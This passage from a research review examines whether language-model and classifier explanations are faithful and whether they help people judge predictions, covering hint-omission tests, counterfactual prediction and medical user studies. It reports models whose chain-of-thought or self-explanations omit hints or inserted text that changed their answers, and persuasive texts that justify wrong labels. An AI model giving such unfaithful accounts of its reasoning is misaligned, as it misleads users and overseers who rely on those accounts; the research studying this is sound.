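Atanasova and colleagues warn that these figures don't estimate how many explanations are unfaithful in ordinary use. Trying more insertions would probably find more failures. An inserted word might also affect the prediction indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to other words, although the researchers expect this to be rare.

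Their second test turns the explanation into a new input. One model labeled a pair "neutral" because people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. It should then also answer "neutral" when the two sentences are just "People are talking" and "They are having a chat," but it answered "entailment". On e-SNLI, 8–10% of all explanations failed this test, although the researchers could construct a new input for fewer than half of them. On the common-sense task, 23–40% failed. Some of these may be wrongly counted as failures, since the shortened input lacks context that the model had used.

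An explanation can also pass the insertion test by repeating the whole input, which always contains the inserted word. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) prevents this by requiring an explanation to mention the insertion if and only if the insertion changed the decision. Over a whole dataset, the corresponding score is the correlation between an insertion's influence on the decision and its mention in the explanation, so a model that mentions everything gets no credit. The researchers reward the model for following this rule during training. A model trained this way could perhaps learn to report inserted words without reporting other influences on its decisions any more faithfully.

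*Walk the Talk?* (2025) extends the idea from words to concepts, such as a patient's age. It measures how strongly each concept affects the model's answers and how often the explanations cite that concept. It defines faithfulness as the agreement between these two measures.

### Leaving out a planted hint

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues applied similar reasoning to large language models. They added a cue that favoured a particular answer, such as a pattern in the order of the choices, and checked whether the chain-of-thought mentioned it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) credits them with the foundational demonstration that such a cue can substantially change a model's answers without being mentioned in its written reasoning.

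This test is still useful for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because hints still mislead them. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 such models and found that hints changed between 20% and 45% of their answers, depending on the model. Critics say the test is losing its value because newer models are harder to mislead. That criticism may apply better to some of the older cues, since reordering the answer options had the least influence of the six types of hint.

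Many of these models write a long "thinking" text before the answer that users see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that a misleading hint had influenced. The visible answer omitted the hint about two-thirds of the time. Only the thinking text mentioned it in 55.4% of cases, neither text did in 11.8%, both did in 32.4%, and only the visible answer did in 0.5%. The researchers detected mentions by keyword, so a thinking text that merely repeats the hint also counts.

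Asking the model afterwards what influenced its answer doesn't help much. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted text into the models' reasoning, which reliably changed their answers, but the models rarely mentioned the inserted text when asked. Even Qwen3-235B, which disclosed plausible insertions more often, disclosed only 17.9% of the extreme ones.

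*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Every short explanation omits something, and an explanation can be incomplete without being false. But users who want to know whether a classifier relied on something it should have ignored need to be told about the hint.

### Predicting the answers to other questions

An explanation should also hold beyond the case it explains. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It said yes, explaining that a BLT contains bacon and that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said that pork belly is not hard to find there. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it gave a false impression of how GPT-4 answers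 such questions.

To measure this, a language model writes new questions that the explanation seems to settle. Readers infer how the explained model would answer each one, or say that the explanation doesn't settle it. Precision is the share of the settled questions $C^*$ for which the reader's inference $h(x')$ matches the model's actual answer $o_{x'}$. Generality is one minus the average similarity $\alpha$ between pairs of settled questions:

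$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*}\mathbb{1}[h(x') = o_{x'}], \qquad \text{generality} = 1 - \operatorname{mean}_{x' \ne x''}\,\alpha(x', x'')$$

Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", and the new questions are about sparrows, penguins, ostriches and bats. The explanation applies to the first three, so a reader will expect "yes" each time. If the model answers "yes" only for sparrows, it matches one of the reader's three expectations, and precision is 1/3. Generality is one minus the average similarity between pairs of these three questions. One way to measure similarity is to divide the number of words two questions share by the number of different words they contain, ignoring common words such as "can". "Can sparrows fly?" and "Can penguins fly?" share one word of three, as do the other pairs, so generality is 2/3. An explanation that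 covered only sparrows would have a precision of 1 but would let the reader predict fewer answers.

On yes/no questions that required several facts, human readers achieved a precision of about 77% with GPT-3.5's explanations and 81–84% with GPT-4's, compared with about 50% for guessing. Writing the reasoning before the answer instead of after it made no clear difference. An explanation's plausibility had a correlation of only about 0.02 with its precision. Careless ratings alone don't explain this low correlation, because the raters' plausibility scores had a correlation of almost 0.4 with one another.

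Chen and colleagues also made models explain the answer they had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, which is worse than guessing. A test on new questions can therefore expose the kind of argument, written to justify a given answer, that Ajwani and colleagues' raters found convincing. The test did not include a comparison with readers who had no explanation, so we can't tell how much of the 80% came from the explanations and how much from common sense.

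### Do self-explanations help predict current models?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added that comparison. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on yes/no classifications such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to leave. Other language models saw one case with the model's answer, and predicted its answer for a second case that differed in at most two features. The second case came from the same dataset, so the researchers didn't have to invent patients. They report the improvement as a share of what was possible:

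$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If the explanation raises accuracy from 75% to 82%, it adds 7 of the 25 percentage points missing from a perfect score, which is a gain of 28%. Every model's explanations raised accuracy, with gains between 11% and 37%.

This doesn't yet show that the explanations contained information about the models themselves, because any sensible remarks about heart disease might help. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The second model had access only to the input and the answer.

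| Model explained | Gain from its own explanation | Gain from another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations were better than another model's explanations for every model family, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues attribute the difference to privileged self-knowledge. But another model's explanation provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of what the predictors learned was how a competent model would treat such a case. The remaining tenth may not require introspection, because a model that overrates cholesterol will tend to do so both when it answers and when it explains, even if it can't observe its own processing.

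The average also obscures the 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, that led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 drove straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

Step-by-step reasoning also mixes general and model-specific information. In their comparison with verbalised attributions, Hong and Roth found that giving a predictor a model's chain-of-thought raised the share of that model's answers it predicted correctly by 18 to 24 percentage points. An explanation written after the answer added only 3 to 4 points, less than a template that quoted the most important sentence. But Llama's chain-of-thought also improved predictions of other models' answers, by 18 points on average, compared with 24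 for Llama's own answers.

All these predictors were language models, and people seem to benefit much less from explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes/no questions, first without and then with its explanation of the original answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct answers out of 700. Language models in the same role improved by about 15 or 30 points on average, depending on the model's strength.

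People's accuracy rose by six points when the researchers' altered question included additional background facts, but fell by two when GPT-3.5 had written the altered question. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail. One saw an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would judge police work dangerous.

A self-explanation may be least faithful when the answer is wrong. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) studied models that decide whether two records refer to the same thing. Claude 4.6's explanations were much less faithful for its wrong answers than for its right ones (a difference of 0.47 in the faithfulness score). Adding examples to the prompt reduced the difference to 0.09. ChatGPT-5 and LLaMA-3.1 showed almost no difference.

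### What a test of faithfulness can establish

A test can prove that a particular explanation fails. If inserting the word "blue" changes the label, an explanation that doesn't mention the word has left out something that affected the label. If GPT-5.2 changes its answer when the men and women in a scenario swap places, the principle it cited did not determine its choice. A test can also show how well explanations predict a model's answers on a given set of inputs.

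A test of whether readers can predict the classifier's label from an explanation can't prove that the stated reason produced the label, because a false reason can predict well. The three-word classifier adds 2.0 for "superb" whatever the rest of the review contains. If its explanation were "The reviewer admired the film," a reader who believed this would usually predict the label correctly, because most reviews that contain "superb" are admiring. The review "Not superb" would reveal the mistake, but only if the test included it.

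The choice of inputs therefore explains part of the disagreement. Mayne and colleagues measure how useful explanations are on average across realistic cases, whereas the insertion and hint tests are designed to find cases where explanations fail. The same model can do well on the first kind of test and badly on the second. The first kind is more relevant to anticipating a classifier's routine decisions, and the second to checking whether it uses a forbidden shortcut that its explanations leave out.

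Chance complicates both kinds of test because language models can give different answers and explanations for the same input. *From Plausible to Actionable* therefore argues that a single run is not definitive evidence. Mayne and colleagues estimated how much this matters by running two models repeatedly. Even a predictor that always gave Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of only 77.8%, because the model sometimes answers differently. The actual gain with the model's explanations was 35.6%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

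## Do explanations in words help people judge a classifier's predictions?

Predicting a classifier's answers and knowing when to believe them are different skills. Someone who knows the three weights of the sentiment classifier can predict its answer to any review, but has to read "Not superb" to notice that the answer "positive" is wrong. Conversely, an experienced doctor may be unable to predict how a classifier will label an X-ray, but still recognise a wrong label immediately.

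People who work with a classifier mostly need to judge its predictions, accepting the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones. Suppose a classifier with two categories is right in a share $a$ of cases, and a person accepts a share $r$ of its right predictions and a share $w$ of its wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong prediction leaves only the right category, so the person's accuracy is

$$a\,r + (1-a)(1-w).$$

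The share $w$ measures over-reliance. An explanation can raise accuracy by lowering $w$, but it can also do so by making people accept more predictions of both kinds. Here is an invented example with a classifier that is right 70% of the time:

| | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 50% | 71% |
| An explanation that increases trust | 90% | 60% | 75% |
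| An explanation that exposes mistakes | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| Accepting everything | 100% | 100% | 70% |

The trusting readers in the second row are more accurate than people without an explanation, but no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Overall accuracy therefore can't show whether an explanation improved people's judgement. Researchers have to measure accuracy separately for the classifier's right and wrong predictions.

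### Chest X-rays with text, heatmaps or both

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, asked 85 doctors and medical students to each read 80 chest X-rays with a classifier's help. The participants were trained to read X-rays but were not radiologists. For each image, the classifier suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant answered whether it was not present, maybe present or definitely present. The researchers chose the images so that the suggestion was right 70% of the time, as judged by a majority of three radiologists.

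Each participant saw 20 images with the suggestion alone, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a text explanation and 20 with both. The researchers presented these as four different AI models, but the same classifier made all the predictions.

Grad-CAM produced the heatmaps. A generator trained on sentences from real radiology reports produced the text from the predicted finding and the features the classifier had extracted from the image. Like Hendricks and colleagues' generator for birds, it received no information about how the classifier had weighted those features. Kayser and colleagues did not measure whether the text or the heatmaps were faithful.

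Accuracy over all the images did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the suggestion was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with the text alone than with the heatmap alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. The text made them more trusting in general. They agreed with 67.3% of the suggestions that came with a text, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

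A clear loss of accuracy on cases with wrong suggestions can leave overall accuracy unchanged. Those cases made up 30% of the total, so a loss of 6.2 points on them lowers overall accuracy by only 1.9 points. A gain of 2.7 points on the other 70% is enough to cancel it.

Participants did not notice the problem. When they ranked the four systems from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), text alone came first with an average of 1.85, followed by text combined with heatmaps at 2.05. Heatmaps alone came last at 3.11, slightly behind no explanation at 2.98. Participants also thought the system with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both made the same share of mistakes.

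### Good explanations of bad advice

Kayser and colleagues also investigated why explanations sometimes helped and sometimes did harm. The three radiologists rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much clinically correct information it contained. This rating concerns the X-ray, so it differs from faithfulness, which concerns the classifier, and plausibility, which concerns the reader.

An explanation can score well even if the suggestion is wrong. A text might correctly describe a hazy patch in the lung, for example, although the patch isn't pneumonia. (GPT-4's arguments for wrong answers, in the experiment by Ajwani and colleagues, similarly got high marks for factual correctness.) The researchers divided the explanations into a more correct and a less correct half, which gives four combinations:

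| | Suggestion wrong | Suggestion right |
|---|---|---|
| Less correct explanation | Helps the reader notice the mistake | Makes the reader doubt good advice |
| More correct explanation | Makes bad advice believable | Supports good advice |

The top left and bottom right cells are the ones in which the explanation and the suggestion match. In these cases, the combination of text and heatmap raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation, and the text alone did nothing for it. The statistical model's estimates were:

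| Explanation matches the suggestion | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text alone | 76.5% |
| No explanation | 77.3% |
| Heatmap alone | 79.1% |
| Text and heatmap | 83.6% |

In the other two cells, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation. The combination lowered it by 3.9 points, although this drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

Quality mattered less for text explanations than for heatmaps. When the classifier's suggestion was right but the explanation was poor, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with heatmaps, because poor text did not lead them to reject the suggestion. But when the suggestion was wrong and the text was comparatively correct, they were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the suggestion than people who saw no explanation.

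A bad heatmap can warn people that the classifier is wrong. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong suggestion found the heatmap more useful the less correct it was. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlights punctuation whenever the classifier is wrong, would help its users in the same way. Participants did not get this kind of warning from bad text explanations, perhaps because the output of a generator trained on radiology reports reads like a radiologist's writing whether or not it is correct.

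The 6.3-point gain is for images where the explanation matched the suggestion. Over all images, the combination had no significant advantage. Nobody reading an X-ray knows in advance whether the two match, so a hospital can't choose to show only the matching explanations. However, matching cases may be more common in practice than in the experiment, because right predictions usually come with more correct explanations, while the researchers picked images to spread the correctness scores as evenly as possible. The gain also remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons, unlike some of the other effects.

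Explanations took time, too. Participants needed 36.0 seconds per image without one and 43.1 seconds with both.

### Members of the public looking at moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment on skin disease, with separate tasks for lay people and doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a different title, but the figures below come from the December 2025 preprint.

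The 623 lay participants first learned the standard checklist for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, which includes an asymmetrical shape, an irregular border and uneven colour. They then decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. A classifier trained for the purpose was right about ten of the 12. Everyone saw its predictions, but different groups saw different things with them:

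- The first group saw only the classifier's confidence.
- The second group saw a Grad-CAM heatmap.
- The third group saw three similar photographs with the same label, which a program found by comparing the classifier's internal features.
- The fourth group saw a short text by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

GPT-4V received only the photograph and the predicted label. It was instructed to explain the diagnosis to a lay person in brief bullet points, follow the checklist and list only criteria it was certain of. It therefore justified whatever label it was given, with no information about how the classifier had reached it.

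Without help, participants were right 69.7% of the time, and with the AI they were right 75.8% of the time. The table gives the change in percentage points for each group:

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| GPT-4V text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

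The order is the same in the first two columns. Whatever made people more accurate when the classifier was right also made them less accurate when it was wrong, as one would expect if the explanations mainly increased trust. Text produced a larger gain and a larger loss than confidence alone, but neither difference was statistically significant by itself. However, the gap in accuracy between when the classifier was right and when it was wrong was significantly wider with text (p = 0.035), so the evidence that text increased reliance is stronger than the evidence that it increased accuracy.

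As with the X-rays, even low-quality text was convincing. Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the classifier was right, low-quality texts raised accuracy by about 9 points more than low-quality sets of similar photographs, and by 11 or 12 points more than low-quality heatmaps.

For example, the classifier mistook an unusual but benign mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V's misleading text supported the diagnosis with the sentence, "The shape of one half does not match the other half." According to Xu and colleagues, GPT-4V rarely invented signs, but it often cited criteria that the mole met only partly or unclearly. Participants had just learned the same criteria, so they may have been especially ready to accept them. When the classifier was wrong, the text also made people's confidence a less reliable sign of whether they were right.

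### Did physicians do better without explanations?

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task: to type in up to three possible diagnoses for photographs of various skin diseases, without any information about the patient. The classifier classified 79% of these images correctly. GPT-4V again received only the photograph and the label, but wrote its explanations for a medical reader.

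Summaries of the results differ in emphasis. Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, stresses that bad advice with a convincing rationale did not lower their accuracy. The preprint gives these improvements over unaided accuracy, which was 11.5% for the first diagnosis and 16.1% for all three:

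| Improvement in percentage points | First diagnosis right | One of three right |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| With heatmap | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| With similar photographs | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| With GPT-4V text | +17.7 | +36.9 |

All four kinds of help were far better than none. Zewe's statement fits the averages for the first diagnosis, but not those for all three diagnoses, where heatmaps came out ahead. Physicians with "only" the prediction also saw the classifier's confidence. Physicians got no detectable extra accuracy from text, but the experiment can't establish that text was worse. Text's shortfall of 8.1 points on the first diagnosis has a margin of error that runs from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better.

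It is also less certain that these physicians resisted bad advice. When the classifier was wrong, their accuracy changed by no more than about two points with any kind of explanation, but they were right about only one image in nine, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Copying a wrong diagnosis from the AI would not have lowered the score of a physician who would otherwise have given a different wrong one.

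To deal with the difficulty of the task, the researchers also tested 320 medical students on it. They called participants deferential if they were right only on images that the classifier got right. Deference was about 7 percentage points more common among students than among physicians. This comparison is fairer, but the measure has the same weakness, because someone who rejects the AI's wrong answer and then gives a different wrong answer also counts as deferential.

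Physicians may have relied on the classifier too little. With its help, their first diagnosis was right about a third of the time, even though the classifier was right for about four in five images.

Text did help the physicians in one way, by making their confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with GPT-4V's explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. This is useful because a doctor who knows they are unsure can order a test or refer the patient to a specialist.

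Other evidence suggests that explanations can help specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The higher average doesn't show whether they got better at rejecting wrong predictions or only accepted more of the right ones.

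### Seeing the AI's answer first

In both experiments, Xu and colleagues varied when participants saw the AI's answer. Half made their own diagnosis before seeing it. The other half saw it immediately, then reconsidered their diagnosis after the answer had disappeared from the screen.

Lay people and physicians were about as accurate in their final answers whether or not the AI's answer came first, but more of them were deferential to the AI when it did. Among lay people, the deferential share rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19 points, in the group that read GPT-4V's text.

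Columbia DBMI describes this as a weak point in the physicians' resistance to bad advice. This is plausible because a doctor who has already committed to a diagnosis can compare the explanation with it. But the researchers divided 153 physicians among eight groups, so the 19-point difference amounts to about four people.

Some evidence therefore supports asking people for their own answer first, to guard against over-reliance. This has little downside if final accuracy stays the same, though people must make two decisions in every case.

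### Does a more persuasive text do more harm?

If fluent text leads people to accept wrong predictions, more persuasive text might lead them to accept even more. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* with 320 people recruited online. Half of them judged whether a pupil had passed a course, and half judged whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Both groups saw a short list of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time.

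GPT-4o was the classifier. It received the facts, gave its prediction and then explained it in the same reply. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

The researchers had predicted that accuracy would fall as explanations became more persuasive, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions, whereas reliance did. People followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The persuasive style had a similar effect that fell just short of significance. The extreme style had a smaller effect, and its exaggerated and manipulative language may have put people off.

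It may seem odd that people could follow a fairly good classifier more often without becoming more accurate. By the formula above, a change of $\Delta r$ in the acceptance of right predictions and $\Delta w$ in the acceptance of wrong ones changes accuracy by

$$a\,\Delta r - (1-a)\,\Delta w.$$

If $a$ is 70% and people's rates of accepting right and wrong predictions both rise by 5 points, accuracy should rise by 2 points, which is too little to detect reliably with 80 people in each condition. If acceptance of wrong predictions rises by 7 points for every 3 points that acceptance of right ones rises, accuracy doesn't change. Marusich and colleagues looked at the two kinds of prediction separately and found that much of the increase in reliance came from wrong ones. They had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

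Extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down, even though the clock started only after the whole text had appeared.

### When more reliance is a good thing

Defenders of language explanations can argue that their benefits outweigh the harm from over-reliance. If a classifier is usually right, a reader who trusts it more will usually be right more often. The mole experiment supports this, since the group that read GPT-4V's text had the largest losses when the classifier was wrong but also the largest gain overall.

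Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, report the same pattern from 3,855 diagnostic decisions by 257 medical students. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right, which was 73% of the time, and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The expected change is

$$0.73 \times 6.3 - 0.27 \times 4.9 = 4.6 - 1.3 = +3.3 \text{ points}.$$

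On average, the students were better off with explanations, even though they treated the explained AI as 15.2 points more accurate than it was. The study compared advice with and without an explanation, so it doesn't show whether words are riskier than other formats.

The same calculation shows how much the benefit depends on the classifier. Suppose that lay people react to right and wrong predictions about moles exactly as they did in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, but that the classifier is less accurate:

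| Classifier right | Change with confidence alone | Change with GPT-4V text |
|---|---|---|
| 83% (as in the experiment) | +4.7 | +7.7 |
| 75% | +2.8 | +4.8 |
| 60% | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| 50% | −3.0 | −3.9 |

The first row agrees with the measured results to within a tenth of a point. Text is better than confidence alone when the classifier is right more than about 58% of the time, and better than no AI when it is right more than about 61% of the time. These thresholds are low, so the reply is a strong one. Real users might become warier of a classifier that was often wrong, which would reduce the losses in the lower rows. But they would have to find out about the mistakes, and a person who photographs a mole at home may never do so.

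A classifier can also be much less accurate than its average on some groups of cases, such as images from an unfamiliar camera or patients unlike those in its training data. It might be right about 83% of all moles but only half of those in one such group. For patients in that group, a text explanation would do more harm than the classifier's confidence alone, and they couldn't tell this from the text, because GPT-4V writes a justification for the label it receives whether or not the label is correct.

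Counting right answers also treats every mistake as equally bad. When the classifier is 83% accurate, replacing the confidence figure with text adds 4.0 points to people's accuracy through right predictions and takes away 1.1 through wrong ones. The advantage disappears if the mistakes that text causes are more than about 3.7 times as serious as those it prevents. For Khanna and colleagues' students, the threshold is about 3.5. A missed melanoma is surely more than four times as serious as an unnecessary visit to the doctor. In the mole experiment, nearly all of the improvement from AI help came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. For melanomas it rose by 0.5 points, which could easily be chance.

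Greater trust in advice is most useful to people who know little and most dangerous to people with good judgement of their own. Competent students with a realistic sense of their own uncertainty lost the most from explanations of wrong advice (12.4 points), while overconfident novices gained 9.9 points overall. Lay people who deferred to the mole classifier started out less accurate than the others (65.8% compared with 72.5%) and improved more with its help.

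Khanna and colleagues estimate that showing explanations selectively would be worth $2.59 billion a year to health care, compared with $1.82 billion for showing one with every recommendation. Showing them selectively requires a way to predict, before the diagnosis is known, which recommendations are likely to be right.

A more basic problem with defending explanations as a source of trust is that, if they only make people agree with the classifier, it would be simpler to follow the classifier every time. Lay people with AI help classified 75.8% of the moles correctly, compared with 83.3% for the classifier alone. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, 30% of the participants who saw only GPT-4o's prediction were more accurate than GPT-4o. The figure was 31% with neutral explanations, and 22.5% and 23.8% with the two persuasive styles, although these differences could be due to chance.

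A person does better than the classifier only if they catch more of its mistakes than they add by rejecting its right answers. None of these experiments found that text alone helped people do that. The best sign that words can help comes from the X-ray experiment, where people did better with text and a heatmap together than with either one alone, provided that the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice.

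## Under what conditions do explanations in words help?

Explanations in words have had better results in other experiments than in those with X-rays and moles, but only under particular conditions. They seem most useful when readers can use them to check the answer, and there is weaker evidence that arguments against the answer also help. In most of these experiments a language model explained its own answer, so some of the benefits may not carry over to explanations of a separate classifier.

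### When readers can check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's recommendation. The argument covers single decisions and leaves out other uses, such as debugging. In the paper's main example, an AI predicts whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit, and explains a "yes" by drawing one. Finding a route can take a long search, but anyone can quickly follow a drawn one and see whether it crosses a wall. Without the drawing, a person can only trust the AI, ignore it or solve the maze.

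If the AI is right in a share $q$ of cases, the person alone is right in a share $h$, and the person can always tell whether the AI's answer is correct, they will accept the correct answers and solve the other cases themselves. Their accuracy is then

$$q + (1-q)\,h.$$

Fok and Weld use the term "complementary performance" for cases where a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. In one of their examples, the AI is right 10% of the time and the person 80%. Together they are right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of the time, so even a very poor AI can help a good judge.

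Explanations of a classifier rarely allow this kind of check. A highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia can confirm where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise in a film review doesn't confirm that the review is positive, because the reviewer may condemn the film in the last line. A reader can check whether the two halves of GPT-4V's text about a mole match, but not whether the mole is a melanoma. A reader also can't use an explanation to verify a forecast that a defendant will reoffend.

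By this argument, faithfulness matters less for a single decision. A drawn route is useful even if the AI found its answer another way, and a faithful list of a model's weights may not help.

Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 published results. They judged that the explanations did not allow verification in 24 of them. In 21 of these, people working with the AI did not do better than both the AI alone and people alone. In the other three they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. In all five results with verifiable explanations, people working with the AI did better than both. This evidence is limited because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known. Raters who didn't know the results might have classified some explanations differently.

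A later experiment on verbalised attributions fits the argument. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) trained a program to forecast a household's weekly electricity use and had language models turn its SHAP scores into sentences. Language models also acted as the readers, estimating how far off each forecast was. They chose the right error range 41.7% of the time when they had the input data, the SHAP scores and the program's overall error rates, and 39.2% of the time when they also had the sentences. The difference was not significant. The sentences described what had influenced the forecast, and a reader can't use that to check whether the forecast is accurate. The study is unusually close to the case of a separate classifier, but it is only indirect evidence about people because its readers were language models.

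### Logic problems and visual puzzles

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a task in which explanations in words clearly helped. They gave 80 university students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw ChatGPT-5's own explanations, explanations by human experts, or the probability that ChatGPT-5 gave to each option.

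| | Followed a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With expert explanations | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With ChatGPT-5's explanations | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations improved both kinds of decision, which more trust alone can't do. They also made the students more accurate than ChatGPT-5, which scored 60%, though the students still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes. No group worked without AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether their higher accuracy was complementary performance.

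Words did not have this effect on visual puzzles, in which people find the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. Cohen and colleagues tested five groups of 20 students. The group without AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and the groups with AI solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant difference between the kinds of help. Students corrected 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers when Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained its choice and 37.5% when they saw probabilities from a separate puzzle-solving network. In an earlier abstract, the researchers wrote that explanations "substantially suppress" people's ability to recover from the AI's errors. In the revised paper, they report that the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.055) and conclude that no single kind of support is best for every task.

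In a smaller experiment, 27 students saw the AI's answer to each puzzle and then an explanation, either a text or a heatmap. The answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. The explanation did not raise it further (48.8%) but made them more confident.

The checkability argument could explain the difference between the tasks. A reader can compare a written argument about a logic question with the question, but has to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. However, Cohen and colleagues also prompted the models differently, asking ChatGPT-5 to comment on every answer option and Claude to explain only the option it had chosen. Fok and Weld had predicted that this difference would matter. They suggest that if an AI says which of three exits from a maze is nearest, drawing the route to that exit won't help much, but drawing the shortest routes to all three will.

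So the students may have benefited because they could compare the options, not because words suit logic. The expert explanations also support this reading. Cohen and colleagues took them from an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which Fok and Weld had listed among those whose explanations did not allow verification. If ChatGPT-5's explanations did allow it, verifiability depends on the particular text as well as on the task.

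The groups were small, though, and the two tasks used different AI models. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic value for overall accuracy and for error correction on the logic questions, so one is probably a misprint.

These results are about language models explaining their own answers. A separate classifier outputs a score for each category, but no argument for any of them. A writer could put the attribution for each category into words, which would at least let readers compare them. But readers couldn't check an attribution the way they can check an argument about a logic question against the question itself.

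### Reasoning steps or a list of diagnoses

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared formats with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. A control group had no help, and the others had advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

- The short answer gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation.
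- The list gave the five most likely diagnoses in order, each with a brief justification.
- The step-by-step explanation set out the reasoning for a single diagnosis.

| | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no help | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
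| Step by step | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was itself correct. Only the step-by-step format was significantly better than no help, and it was 7.2 points better than the short answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning helps physicians notice GPT-4's errors. The last column only partly supports this, because radiologists resisted wrong advice better with the step-by-step format than with the list, but about as well with the short answer.

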